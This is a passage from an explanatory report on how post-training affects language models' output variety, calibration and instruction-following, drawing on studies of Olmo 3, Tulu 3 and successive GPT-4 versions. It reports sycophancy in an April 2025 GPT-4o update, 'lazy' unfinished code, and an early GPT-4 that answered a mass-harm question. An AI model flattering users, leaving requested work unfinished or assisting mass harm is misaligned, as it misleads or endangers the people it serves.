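- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It had six versions, which differed mainly in what they were rewarded for.

Each version gave 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to stories. Karouzos and colleagues used the same three kinds of measure as Kirk and colleagues and added the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains.

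Think had 38% of the base model's variety in meaning left after SFT, 34% after DPO and 38% after reinforcement learning. Instruct had 62% left after SFT, 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. DPO removed about 37% of the variety that Instruct still had, but only about 11% of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after narrow SFT, the preferred and rejected answers are already so similar that DPO has little left to remove.

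The two lineages differ in starting point as well as data, because Instruct's SFT began from the Think model after its own SFT. Variety fell to 38% of the base model's level in the first SFT run and rose to 62% in the second, so later training can restore some of it. The broader examples probably helped, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of retraining a model that had lost variety.

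In story writing, quality rose but variety fell. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were equivalent to 6.9 effectively different stories, while those from the finished Think and Instruct models were equivalent to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's wording became far more varied, with its score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, even as its stories became more similar in meaning. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety, but its stories were preferred to the base model's only about half the time.

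Some of the lost variety was mistakes, which users wouldn't miss. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, about 83% of the drop remained among answers that followed the instructions, so the loss was mostly of different ways to comply. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the drop remained.

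RL-Zero retained 93% of the base model's variety on average, but it followed the IFEval instructions only 49% of the time, compared with 79% for Think. Having Think answer without its usual written reasoning didn't restore variety, which suggests that the loss comes from the trained model rather than the format of its answers.

These results apply only indirectly to human feedback. Instruct's DPO data included preferences judged by GPT models, and the reinforcement learning stage used rewards that could be checked automatically.

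### Favourites the base model already had

A third possibility is that base models already have strong preferences that appear only when the model starts to answer like an assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with metaphors. They gave three base models the beginning of a sentence about time and let them finish it 100 times. With a plain introduction, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, from a rubber band to a worm. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of its metaphors called time a river. With that opening, Olmo 3 called time a thief in 85% of cases and Qwen3 in 76%.

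Next, the researchers gave the Llama base model a small amount of SFT, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. The metaphors taught the format but contained none of the images they were looking for. The trained model still often repeated certain images. Across five topics, including time, doubt and hope, the most common image for each topic appeared in 39% of metaphors on average.

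Fortier and colleagues then added one example per topic to the training data. When the example used the image the model already used most, that image's average share rose to 69%, but the model didn't start using unlikely food images, such as time as a sandwich, when the example contained one. They concluded that SFT can reveal and amplify the base model's preferences but can't introduce new ones.

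Their own follow-up weakens the second half of that conclusion. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to learn it, and seven was less than 1% of the training examples. Commercial SFT datasets are far larger and may repeat a pattern many times. The favourites also sometimes differed between the base model, the researchers' SFT version and Meta's assistant, which was trained from the same base.

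The base model's preferences also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt gave three well-known metaphors, Llama called time a river in 82% of its completions. With three less conventional metaphors, it did so in 27%, and most of the other completions were spread over 26 other images. This suggests that a base model contains many possible sets of favourites and that later training makes one of them the default.

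When SFT stops a model from answering the lighthouse prompt with more assignments or a marking scheme, this lowers measured variety without removing any story ideas. A fairer comparison with the base model would use a prompt that reliably gets it to write stories.

### Why the studies disagree

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of variety mainly to DPO. The main evidence comes from three related models: Mistral 7B, an SFT version of it, and Zephyr, which adds DPO to the SFT version. Each model answered 200 factual questions ten times, and Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. All ten answers fell into one group on no questions for the base model, three questions (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4%) after DPO. The evidence for DPO's larger effect therefore rests on a difference of five questions between the SFT model and Zephyr.

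Liu's other measures of the same models show different splits of the loss between SFT and DPO. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and to 8.01 at DPO, so the two losses were almost equal. Token entropy, the spread of probability over possible next tokens, fell from 1.175 to 1.055 at SFT and to 0.776 at DPO, so the loss at DPO was more than twice the loss at SFT.

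The table shows these results alongside those for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, an open family built on Llama 3.1. Higher numbers mean more variety, but scales differ between rows, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Models | Tested by | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Karouzos and colleagues | Variety in meaning, % of base | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
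| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | Karouzos and colleagues | Variety in meaning, % of base | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | Fortier and colleagues | 1 minus average similarity in meaning | Not tested | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.169 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | Fortier and colleagues | 1 minus average similarity in meaning | Not tested | 0.294 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Mistral and Zephyr, 7B | Liu | Groups among 10 answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | No such stage |
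| Tulu 3, 8B | Liu | Groups among 10 answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | Not tested | 9.31 |

Fortier and colleagues produced their rows by having each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They emphasized that answers were already very similar after SFT and that DPO made them only modestly more so. But they left the base models out of this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity SFT caused. DPO's effect also looks larger as a share of the variety left after SFT. It removed about 15% of that variety in the smaller Olmo 3 model and about a third in Tulu 3.

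The two sets of results for Tulu 3 conflict. Liu found that SFT reduced the number of groups and that the later stages restored most of them, leaving no significant difference from the base model. Fortier and colleagues found that Tulu 3's answers became much more alike at the DPO stage. If DPO were generally the main cause of lost variety, Liu's Tulu 3 figures should show it too.

Part of the conflict may come from measuring wording in one case and meaning in the other. The two measures can give very different results, as they did for Think's stories. In Liu's largest test, a finished assistant from the Qwen3 family gave ten answers that were similar character by character on 40% of questions, but similar in meaning on 79%. A test based on shared characters can therefore miss a model that keeps rephrasing one idea.

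This can't be the whole explanation, because Fortier and colleagues also measured wording and found that Tulu 3 became more repetitive at DPO. The studies also differed in that Liu asked factual questions and normally cut answers off at 40 tokens, while Fortier and colleagues made open-ended requests and allowed 2,048. When Liu tested Qwen3 on 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group from 32% to 8%. That is a much bigger change than any training stage made in Zephyr.

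SFT lowered variety relative to the base model in every lineage where researchers tested both. The effects of later stages ranged from a large further loss to a partial recovery. Differences in data and training recipes could produce this range even if every study measured variety the same way.

The biggest drop in variety in Liu's experiments was in Qwen3, from an average of 9.26 groups for the base model to 3.58 for the finished assistant. The training stage responsible is unknown because the developers haven't published a checkpoint trained with SFT alone.

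### Views a model can no longer adopt

The tests so far left the choice of answer to the model. A narrow default matters less if users can get a different answer by asking for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) examined whether training also makes this harder. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual freedom over loyalty to a group. They did this for each side of six disagreements.

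SFT, DPO and RLHF all made the models choose the trained side by default, even on topics that the training hadn't covered. With SFT, this happened on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, all three methods also made the models worse at answering from the opposite side when the prompt explicitly told them to. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made this decline greater after the same number of training steps.

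Only a small share of the failures were outright refusals. In most cases, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the view in the instruction. Dierking and colleagues gave the worst-affected Llama models a little extra training in matching answers to views. The models' success at both identifying and adopting the requested view rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers mostly stayed the same.

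Answering from a requested viewpoint is a form of compliance, so heavy training on one kind of answer can reduce compliance and also narrow the model's default answers. Compliance and variety therefore don't always trade off. But the experiment was deliberately extreme, with nearly all the training pushing in one direction, whereas commercial post-training combines many goals. It also measured which view a model expressed, not how much its answers to the same prompt varied.

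SFT did the same kind of damage as RLHF and DPO, so this work gives no reason to single out preference training. It also shows what further training can do to a finished model from the GPT-4 family, since OpenAI had post-trained GPT-4.1 mini before the researchers started.

### What each answer implies for repeated rounds

None of these experiments repeated RLHF with fresh human comparisons and measured variety after every round. Their implications for a series of GPT-4 versions depend on which training stage causes most of the loss of variety.

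If narrow example answers are the main cause of lost variety, a model would have little left when its first round of RLHF began, and later rounds could remove only a little more. GPT-4 would have been narrow from its first release. Its variety could rise in a later version if OpenAI used broader SFT examples, as happened with Olmo 3 Instruct. We would expect variety to jump in both directions as the data changed, rather than decline steadily.

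If preference training is the main cause, losses can build up when each round starts from the previous model and rewards similar answers. Olmo 3 Instruct had 62% of its base model's variety after SFT, and DPO removed 37% of that, leaving 39%. If two more rounds each removed the same share, variety would fall to about 25% and then 15%. Later rounds may remove a smaller share, however. The next stage of Instruct's training removed only about 13% of what remained, although it used a different kind of reward.

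If the favourites come from the base model, feedback would mostly strengthen existing preferences. Versions of GPT-4 built on the same base model would then tend to share favourite plots and images, even if OpenAI collected new comparisons for each. A version with new pretraining data could have different favourites even if its feedback training stayed the same. A few unusual examples would also not be enough to make a model more original. In the metaphor experiment, one example was enough to strengthen an old favourite, while a new image needed at least five.

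## GPT-4 before and after its first feedback training

OpenAI let very few outsiders use GPT-4's base model, so nearly all the direct evidence of what feedback training did to GPT-4 comes from OpenAI. Its measurements show that post-training before the March 2023 release left exam scores about the same but made the model's probabilities a much worse guide to whether its answers were right. These measurements don't cover variety or originality, for which the only evidence is small studies of the finished model and anecdotes from users. The clearest finding from these is that GPT-4 often wrote rhymed poems when asked for unrhymed ones.

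### Exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the RLHF model on 28 sets of multiple-choice exam questions, ranging from law school admission tests and Advanced Placement (AP) exams for high-school students to sommelier theory exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. A first-party measurement of one model before and after training is the strongest kind of evidence available.

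Individual scores moved much more than the average. They rose on 13 of the sets and fell on 15.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Questions | Base model | RLHF model | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| AP English Literature | 55 | 63.6% | 69.1% | +3 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
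| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |

Most of these exams are so short that a few questions can change the score a lot, so chance could explain many of the changes. The drop on the medical test is harder to attribute to chance because that test is long.

The comparison measures knowledge and reasoning but hardly tests whether a model follows instructions. OpenAI's published sample prompt gives five solved problems before the new one, so even a base model can continue the pattern. The model writes one explanation at a low temperature and then picks the most probable answer letter, so the test doesn't measure how much its answers would vary. OpenAI left out essays and other free-response questions because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Those essays would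 have been the best evidence of whether training changed GPT-4's writing.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses the truth over popular falsehoods. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the familiar saying is the wrong choice. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, while the RLHF model did much better. OpenAI didn't check whether its feedback data contained questions from the test, so part of the gain may come from training on them. Even so, the result is evidence that feedback doesn't always push a model towards familiar text. If raters reward the truth over a well-known phrase, training can make the phrase less likely.

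### Confidence in its answers

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives to answers match how often those answers are right. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 80% on each of 100 questions, about 80 of the answers should be right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports calibration on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

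OpenAI used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to measure calibration before and after post-training. It sorted the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A to D into bins, then compared the probabilities in each bin with the share of those answers that were correct. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, rose from 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) for the base model to 0.074 (7.4 points) for the finished one. This is also a first-party measurement, but OpenAI compared the models only before and after all post-training, so the result doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

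A model's calibration can get worse without changing its exam score. Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 70, 15, 10 and 5% to the four answers on a multiple-choice question, and its first choice is right on 70% of such questions. If training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, they become about 93, 4, 2 and 0.5%. The model still picks the same answer, so its score doesn't change, but it is now overconfident by about 23 percentage points.

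The same squaring would make stories more alike, as it did with the four lighthouse plots when raters preferred familiar text. A model's overconfidence on exams is therefore a reason to suspect that its writing is less varied.

The change in calibration is only a reason to suspect a loss of variety, because the two are different things. A model that gave every right answer a 99% probability would be almost perfectly calibrated, yet it would nearly always choose the same letter for a given question. A model that gave each letter about 25% would vary its answers as much as possible, but it would be badly calibrated if the letter it ranked slightly highest were right 80% of the time. An exam question also has one right answer, while a story prompt has many good ones, and raters may reward the two differently. Training could therefore make the model choose one letter more consistently without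 reducing the variety of its plots.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes some overconfidence to how benchmarks are scored. Most give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores on them rewards confident guessing.

Later experiments suggest that the damage to calibration is partly reversible. For *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B further on benchmark tasks such as mathematics and trivia. Qwen3-4B is a small open model whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model well calibrated again. With more reinforcement learning, it got more answers right, but its confidence was hardly any better than before as a guide to which answers were right.

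GPT-4 seems to have kept some information about its own uncertainty. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) asked GPT-4 to state how likely its answers were to be right, and found that the stated figures were substantially better calibrated than its output probabilities, even after the output probabilities were rescaled with the best-fitting temperature. If the same holds for writing, GPT-4 might be able to describe alternatives that it would rarely write by default, and a higher temperature might not fully bring them back. The paper did not test this, and used questions that have right answers.

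### What early users reported

Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine learning group at Microsoft Research, had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), he recalled asking the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making pictures with code. He was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online for the model to copy. The drawing was abstract but had the right parts, including a horn and a tail, and it convinced him that the model had some concept of a unicorn.

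In his talk *Sparks of AGI* at MIT on 22 March 2023, Bubeck said he had repeated the request as OpenAI continued to train the model. The unicorns improved for a while, then got worse once OpenAI started training the model for safety.

Bubeck's story is an anecdote, though people often cite it as proof that safety training makes a model less capable or less creative. He was unusually well placed to notice a change, but he gave no scores or counts, and the same request can produce a good drawing one day and a poor one the next. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the versions he tried. A cruder unicorn is a loss of quality, but it doesn't show that the drawings had become more alike or less original. The story is also consistent with the steady exam average, since no exam in the comparison asked for a drawing.

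Nathan Labenz, who helped test GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before its release, called an early version "totally amoral" in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. He said that it did whatever the user asked, without refusing or scolding, and even answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. This version readily complied with users' requests but followed almost no content rules. If his memory is right, the later safety training deliberately reduced compliance with some requests.

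Labenz's account also suggests that early testers weren't using the base model, which often continues a question instead of answering it. In one of OpenAI's own examples, an early version was asked where to find cheap cigarettes. It identified itself as an AI model developed by OpenAI and declined to help, so it must already have had some assistant training, and it clearly wasn't the version Labenz described. "Early GPT-4" thus covers several partly trained models, and comparing one of them with the March release leaves out the effects of the training that model had already received.

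### Poems that rhyme against instructions

Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Bits of Grass*, asked GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5 models for 300 poems each in the style of Walt Whitman, who wrote without rhyme or regular four-line stanzas. Most of the models' poems rhymed and came in four-line stanzas. When the researchers pointed this out to GPT-4 in conversation and asked for a different structure, it still wrote rhymed four-line stanzas most of the time.

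When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the text of ten Whitman poems, it reproduced five almost word for word, so ignorance of his work doesn't explain its poor imitations. They also trained a classifier to tell GPT-4's imitations from the originals, and it sorted all 200 test poems correctly. When they put 17 of Whitman's poems into the prompt as examples, about a quarter of GPT-4's poems broke away from the rhymed form, but the classifier still sorted 199 of 200 correctly. Its accuracy fell to 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%, on poems from an older GPT-3 model that the same team had fine-tuned on Whitman. A weaker model could therefore do the task after a little training on his poems.

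This small study covers one poet, and the paper describes the 17-example test as preliminary. The classifier's decisions don't show which features identified GPT-4's writing. The subjects of the poems came from two other poets, William Ernest Henley and Christina Rossetti, and some may not have suited Whitman's style.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) found the same habit on a larger scale. It compared 5,700 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 24 forms and styles and on about 40 subjects, with 3,700 poems from two American poetry organizations. The models' poems were much more uniform and relied heavily on rhyme, four-line stanzas, a regular iambic beat and words such as "heart", "echo" and "whisper". Poems by many different people would be more varied than the output of two models however the models were trained, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training.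 But GPT-4 followed some instructions about form well. Its sonnets usually had 14 lines and its villanelles 19. It seems to have had most trouble with instructions that clashed with its usual style.

The writer Gwern Branwen, who has long experimented with OpenAI's models, blames preference training for the habit. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Branwen describes tuned models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry and steer unrhymed openings back towards rhyme. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* adds that people mistake the dullness of tuned chatbots for a limit on what language models can write. Branwen doesn't support these opinions with counts or controlled tests.

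One informal comparison supports this view. A user gave GPT-4 and davinci-002, a much weaker OpenAI model without instruction training, the same opening, which announced a non-rhyming poem about pizza. davinci-002 wrote clumsy free verse that soon lost its thread, while GPT-4 wrote tidy rhymes. The comparison covers only one pair of poems, and the models differ in far more than feedback training.

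Raters' habits could produce this result. Almost anyone can tell whether a poem rhymes, but the quality of free verse is hard to judge, so hurried raters may favour a rhymed poem even when the prompt rules out rhyme. Suppose the reward model gives 0.3 points for obeying "no rhymes" and 0.5 points for rhyming. With β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of a rhymed poem by e², or about 7.4. A model that was initially equally likely to write rhymed or unrhymed poems would then rhyme 88% of the time, despite the instruction. If obedience were worth 0.7 points instead, 88% of the poems would be unrhymed.

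A user who asks for free verse and gets rhymed stanzas loses both compliance and variety. In the lighthouse example in the first section, the user lost variety but still got stories that met every condition. The user who wanted free verse also can't rely on the simplest remedy for sameness, which is to ask for something different.

But the habit of rhyming may have other causes. The base model may already have associated the word "poem" most strongly with rhymed verse, much as Llama's base model tended to compare time to a river. GPT-4 may also have been poor at following instructions about what to leave out. An inability to write unrhymed poems is a less convincing explanation, because in February 2024 another user got them from GPT-4 by first asking it whether a rhymed poem would be a good answer to a request for an unrhymed one.

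None of these tests included GPT-4's base model. The most useful additional experiment would be to have it continue Whitman's poems. If it also started rhyming, the habit would predate the feedback training. If it wrote free verse, post-training would be the likely cause of the rhyming, but determining whether SFT or RLHF was responsible would require a checkpoint from between the two.

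## Instruction-following across GPT-4 versions

Later versions of GPT-4 followed instructions better than the early ones, but the improvement wasn't steady. On IFEval, a widely used test, the share of prompts whose instructions GPT-4 fully followed rose from about 77% for the June 2023 snapshot to about 87% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The first GPT-4 Turbo scored no better than the June snapshot, and GPT-4.1 scored slightly below GPT-4.5, which was two months older. The June snapshot ignored several instructions that the March one had followed.

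### How researchers score compliance

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each prompt contains at least one of 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as word limits, forbidden words, a fixed number of paragraphs, or no commas.

One sample prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with instructions to include the name, location and year and to "Use less than 487 words". The sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in about a dozen words. The scoring program counts the words and marks the instruction as followed. It doesn't check the facts, so a wrong answer of the same length would also pass.

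Evaluators can score a response to a prompt with several instructions by the share of instructions it follows or by whether it follows all of them. Suppose a user wants a lighthouse story with a title in double angle brackets, three paragraphs and no commas. A story that meets the first two requirements but contains one comma has followed two of the three instructions, but it has failed the prompt as a whole. The second score is much harder to raise. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all three only 73% of the time.

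Zhou and colleagues also distinguish strict from loose scoring. If an email has to end with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the email fails the strict check because of the added formatting marks. The loose check tests the answer again without the marks, without the first line and without the last line, and accepts it if any of these versions passes. This keeps harmless additions such as "Sure, here it is" from failing an answer, but it can also pass an answer that was too long.

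For many instructions, such as "be funny", a program can't check whether a model complied. Researchers can instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, as LM Arena does on a public website where users compare two unnamed models. But those votes also reflect accuracy, tone and length, so a model can win them without following instructions any better. Researchers can also use a language model as the judge, but it makes errors of its own. MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of what the user said earlier in a conversation, normally uses GPT-4o as its judge. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, this judge often scores answers wrongly. With a different judge, GPT-4o's own score rose from 27.8% to 39.9%.

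### The March and June 2023 snapshots

The best-known evidence against steady improvement comes from a comparison of the two earliest snapshots. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both the same prompts at a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, a model's answers to the same prompt vary little, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
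|---|---|---|
| Put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Reply to a sensitive question without "sorry" or "as an AI model" | 74% | 19% |
| Say whether a number is prime, reasoning step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count "happy numbers", reasoning step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Pick an option in an opinion survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
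| Answer questions through a program that searches Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The biggest drop, from 99.5% to 0.5%, came from capitalization. The June version put its answers in square brackets but capitalized the first letter, which Chen and colleagues counted as a failure. Most users wouldn't mind the capital letter, but it would break a developer's software that looks for an exact string.

The ban on apologies is a better test of compliance. The June version answered 5% of the sensitive questions, down from 21% in March, and refusals are more likely to include an apology. But this can't fully explain why the June version broke the ban more often, because the March version also refused most of these questions and usually left out the forbidden words when told to. In the opinion survey, the June version often replied that it had no personal opinions. OpenAI may have wanted this, in which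 case the model followed its developer's content rules instead of the user's instruction.

Chen and colleagues then tested simple editing instructions, alone and in pairs, on sentences from research papers. When each instruction was given alone, the success rate changed little from the March version to the June version, by −2 percentage points for adding a comma to each word, +4 for removing quotation marks and −1 for capitalizing every letter. The June version's success rate was 9.2 points lower than the March version's when commas were combined with capitals, and 24 points lower when commas were combined with removing quotation marks. In one case, the June version put a comma after every letter instead of every word. For the third pair, capitals and removing quotation marks, the rate fell by only one point. So the June version hadn't become worse at following instructions in general, and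 its decline on pairs varied widely.

The prime-number task drew the most attention. Each prompt asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step, then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime and half were composite. The March version wrote out its steps and averaged 638 characters per answer, while the June version averaged 3.9 because it skipped the steps and gave only the verdict.

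Chen and colleagues also ran the test without asking for steps, which shows how much the request affected accuracy. Without it, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Asking for steps added 24.4 percentage points in March and 0.1 in June. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% when half of the numbers are composite.

The second mathematical task, counting happy numbers, followed the same pattern. A happy number eventually becomes 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning steps, the June version was slightly more accurate, at 32% against the March version's 27%. It fell far behind only when the prompt asked for these steps, because the March version wrote them out at length and the June version left them out.

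On the Wikipedia task, by contrast, the June version matched the correct answer far more often than the March version. The search program needed replies in a set format, and the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form the program couldn't read. OpenAI had fine-tuned the June version to call outside functions, which also requires set formats. This may be why it did better, although nobody has tested the connection.

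### Changed behaviour or lost ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied to the first version of this work in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). That version had tested only prime numbers and found that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, a result repeated in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, while the June version nearly always called them composite. They took this to mean that neither version could really test for primes and that OpenAI's training had only changed the default guess.

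They drew a broader distinction between capability, what a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Models acquire capabilities mainly in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often. Fine-tuning is cheap enough to do frequently, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. They also criticised Chen and colleagues for checking whether the code ran as delivered but not whether it was correct.

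The revised paper, which supplied the figures in the table, addressed both complaints. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and formatting marks around the code, 70% of the June version's programs passed their tests, compared with 52% for March. The June version therefore wrote better code but ignored the instruction to return only code, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The drop in accuracy on prime numbers remained after composite numbers were added to the test, even though Narayanan and Kapoor had found the two versions equally bad.

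The choice of composites probably explains the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites can be recognized by their last digit because they are divisible by 2 or 5. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its 84% overall means it got about 70% of the composites right. Its reasoning may have achieved little more than checking the last digit would have. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that on harder numbers it would list the possible divisors and then state that none worked, without doing the divisions.

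The fall from 84% to 51% is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 lost mathematical ability, but good evidence that it stopped following an instruction, because Narayanan and Kapoor ran the step-by-step prompts themselves and got the same bare answers. They distinguish capability from behaviour, and following an instruction is a matter of behaviour. A user who asks for the steps and gets only "No" hasn't received what they asked for, even if the model could have written the steps. The apologies and the unwanted text around the code are failures of the same kind.

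Such failures may be easy for users to work around. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later said in a talk that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability. In *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023), the March snapshot of GPT-3.5 reproduced 164 software bugs and the June snapshot only 72. The June snapshot was writing complete test files where the researchers' software expected single test methods. When the researchers reworded the prompt to stress that they wanted single methods, performance returned to about the March level. The dispute over GPT-4 did not settle whether a similar change would have restored its written reasoning.

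Nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused the changes. Kathy McKeown of Columbia University suggested to Scientific American that work on safety might have had side effects, while Kapoor guessed that the newer fine-tuning data contained fewer primes. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that some tasks might get worse even as most of its measurements improved. Feedback training, new example answers and fine-tuning for function calls could each have contributed. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI also updated in those months, showed no consistent change in following instructions, and its score on the prime-number task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

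### GPT-4 Turbo and the "laziness" complaints

In November 2023, OpenAI presented the first GPT-4 Turbo as better at tasks that need careful instruction-following, but its IFEval scores don't show an improvement. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on the Chinese model family GLM-4, gives strict scores for whole prompts of 77.1% for the June 2023 GPT-4 snapshot and 75.4% for GPT-4 Turbo. The difference is nine prompts out of 541, which could easily be due to chance. The two models scored almost the same on a Chinese translation of the test.

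In November and December 2023, some developers reported that ChatGPT with GPT-4 had become lazy and was writing incomplete code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5*. Leaving a requested program unfinished is a clear failure to follow instructions, but IFEval isn't designed to detect it, since an unfinished program can still satisfy a word limit.

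OpenAI meant the January 2024 preview to fix this, but it published no figures on how often the old or new version stopped before finishing a task. Although the complaints and the fix are well documented, there is little documentation of how common the problem was or how well the fix worked.

The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.2% in *ChatGLM*, following the instructions in 31 more prompts than the November version. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance. The score on the Chinese prompts also rose, from 69.1% to 72.6%.

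### GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

GPT-4o started at around the same level. In *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation by Microsoft, the May 2024 snapshot scored above 80% on IFEval. By then, the strongest models scored close to 100% on some types of instruction, such as answering in a given language, so those parts of the test could no longer distinguish between them.

OpenAI said that some of the later GPT-4o updates improved instruction-following, but it released little evidence. It announced that the March 2025 update handled detailed instructions better, "especially prompts containing multiple requests". In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, the developer Willison (2025) complained that the release notes amounted to a single tweet, and noted that the new version had reached second place on LM Arena. The ranking shows that voters liked its answers, and better instruction-following may be one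 reason among several.

GPT-4.1, released to developers in April 2025, is the best-documented case. OpenAI compared it with the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which it had advertised mainly for better creative writing, and included GPT-4.5 in the same results.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | GPT-4.1 (Apr 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions a program can check | 81.0% | 88.2% | 87.4% |
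| Multi-IF | Follow such instructions over several turns | 60.9% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| COLLIE | Write text under tight constraints | 50.2% | 72.3% | 65.8% |
| MultiChallenge | Use information from earlier messages | 27.8% | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| OpenAI's internal test, hard prompts | Follow instructions based on developers' real uses | 29.2% | 54.0% | 49.1% |

GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on every test, by 20 points on the hardest prompts in OpenAI's own collection. These prompts cover custom formats, steps in a fixed order, things the model must avoid, and cases where it should admit it doesn't know. Unrequested edits to code fell from 9% to 2%.

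However, OpenAI's own figures show that the newest version was not the best at following instructions, since the older GPT-4.5 matched or beat GPT-4.1 on all five tests. OpenAI still replaced GPT-4.5 because GPT-4.1 was much cheaper and did as well or better on many other tasks.

Early testers found that GPT-4.1 could be "more literal", and OpenAI advised developers to write explicit, specific prompts. Literal reading helps users who spell out everything they want, but it can hurt those who rely on the model to guess the rest. A test made of explicit constraints will measure only the benefit.

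### The update that users liked

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how far users' approval can diverge from their interests. Neowin reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update "improved both intelligence and personality" when he announced it.

After withdrawing the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI gave two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, on 2 May, pointed to the added signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and an immediate rating can't reflect how the advice turns out.

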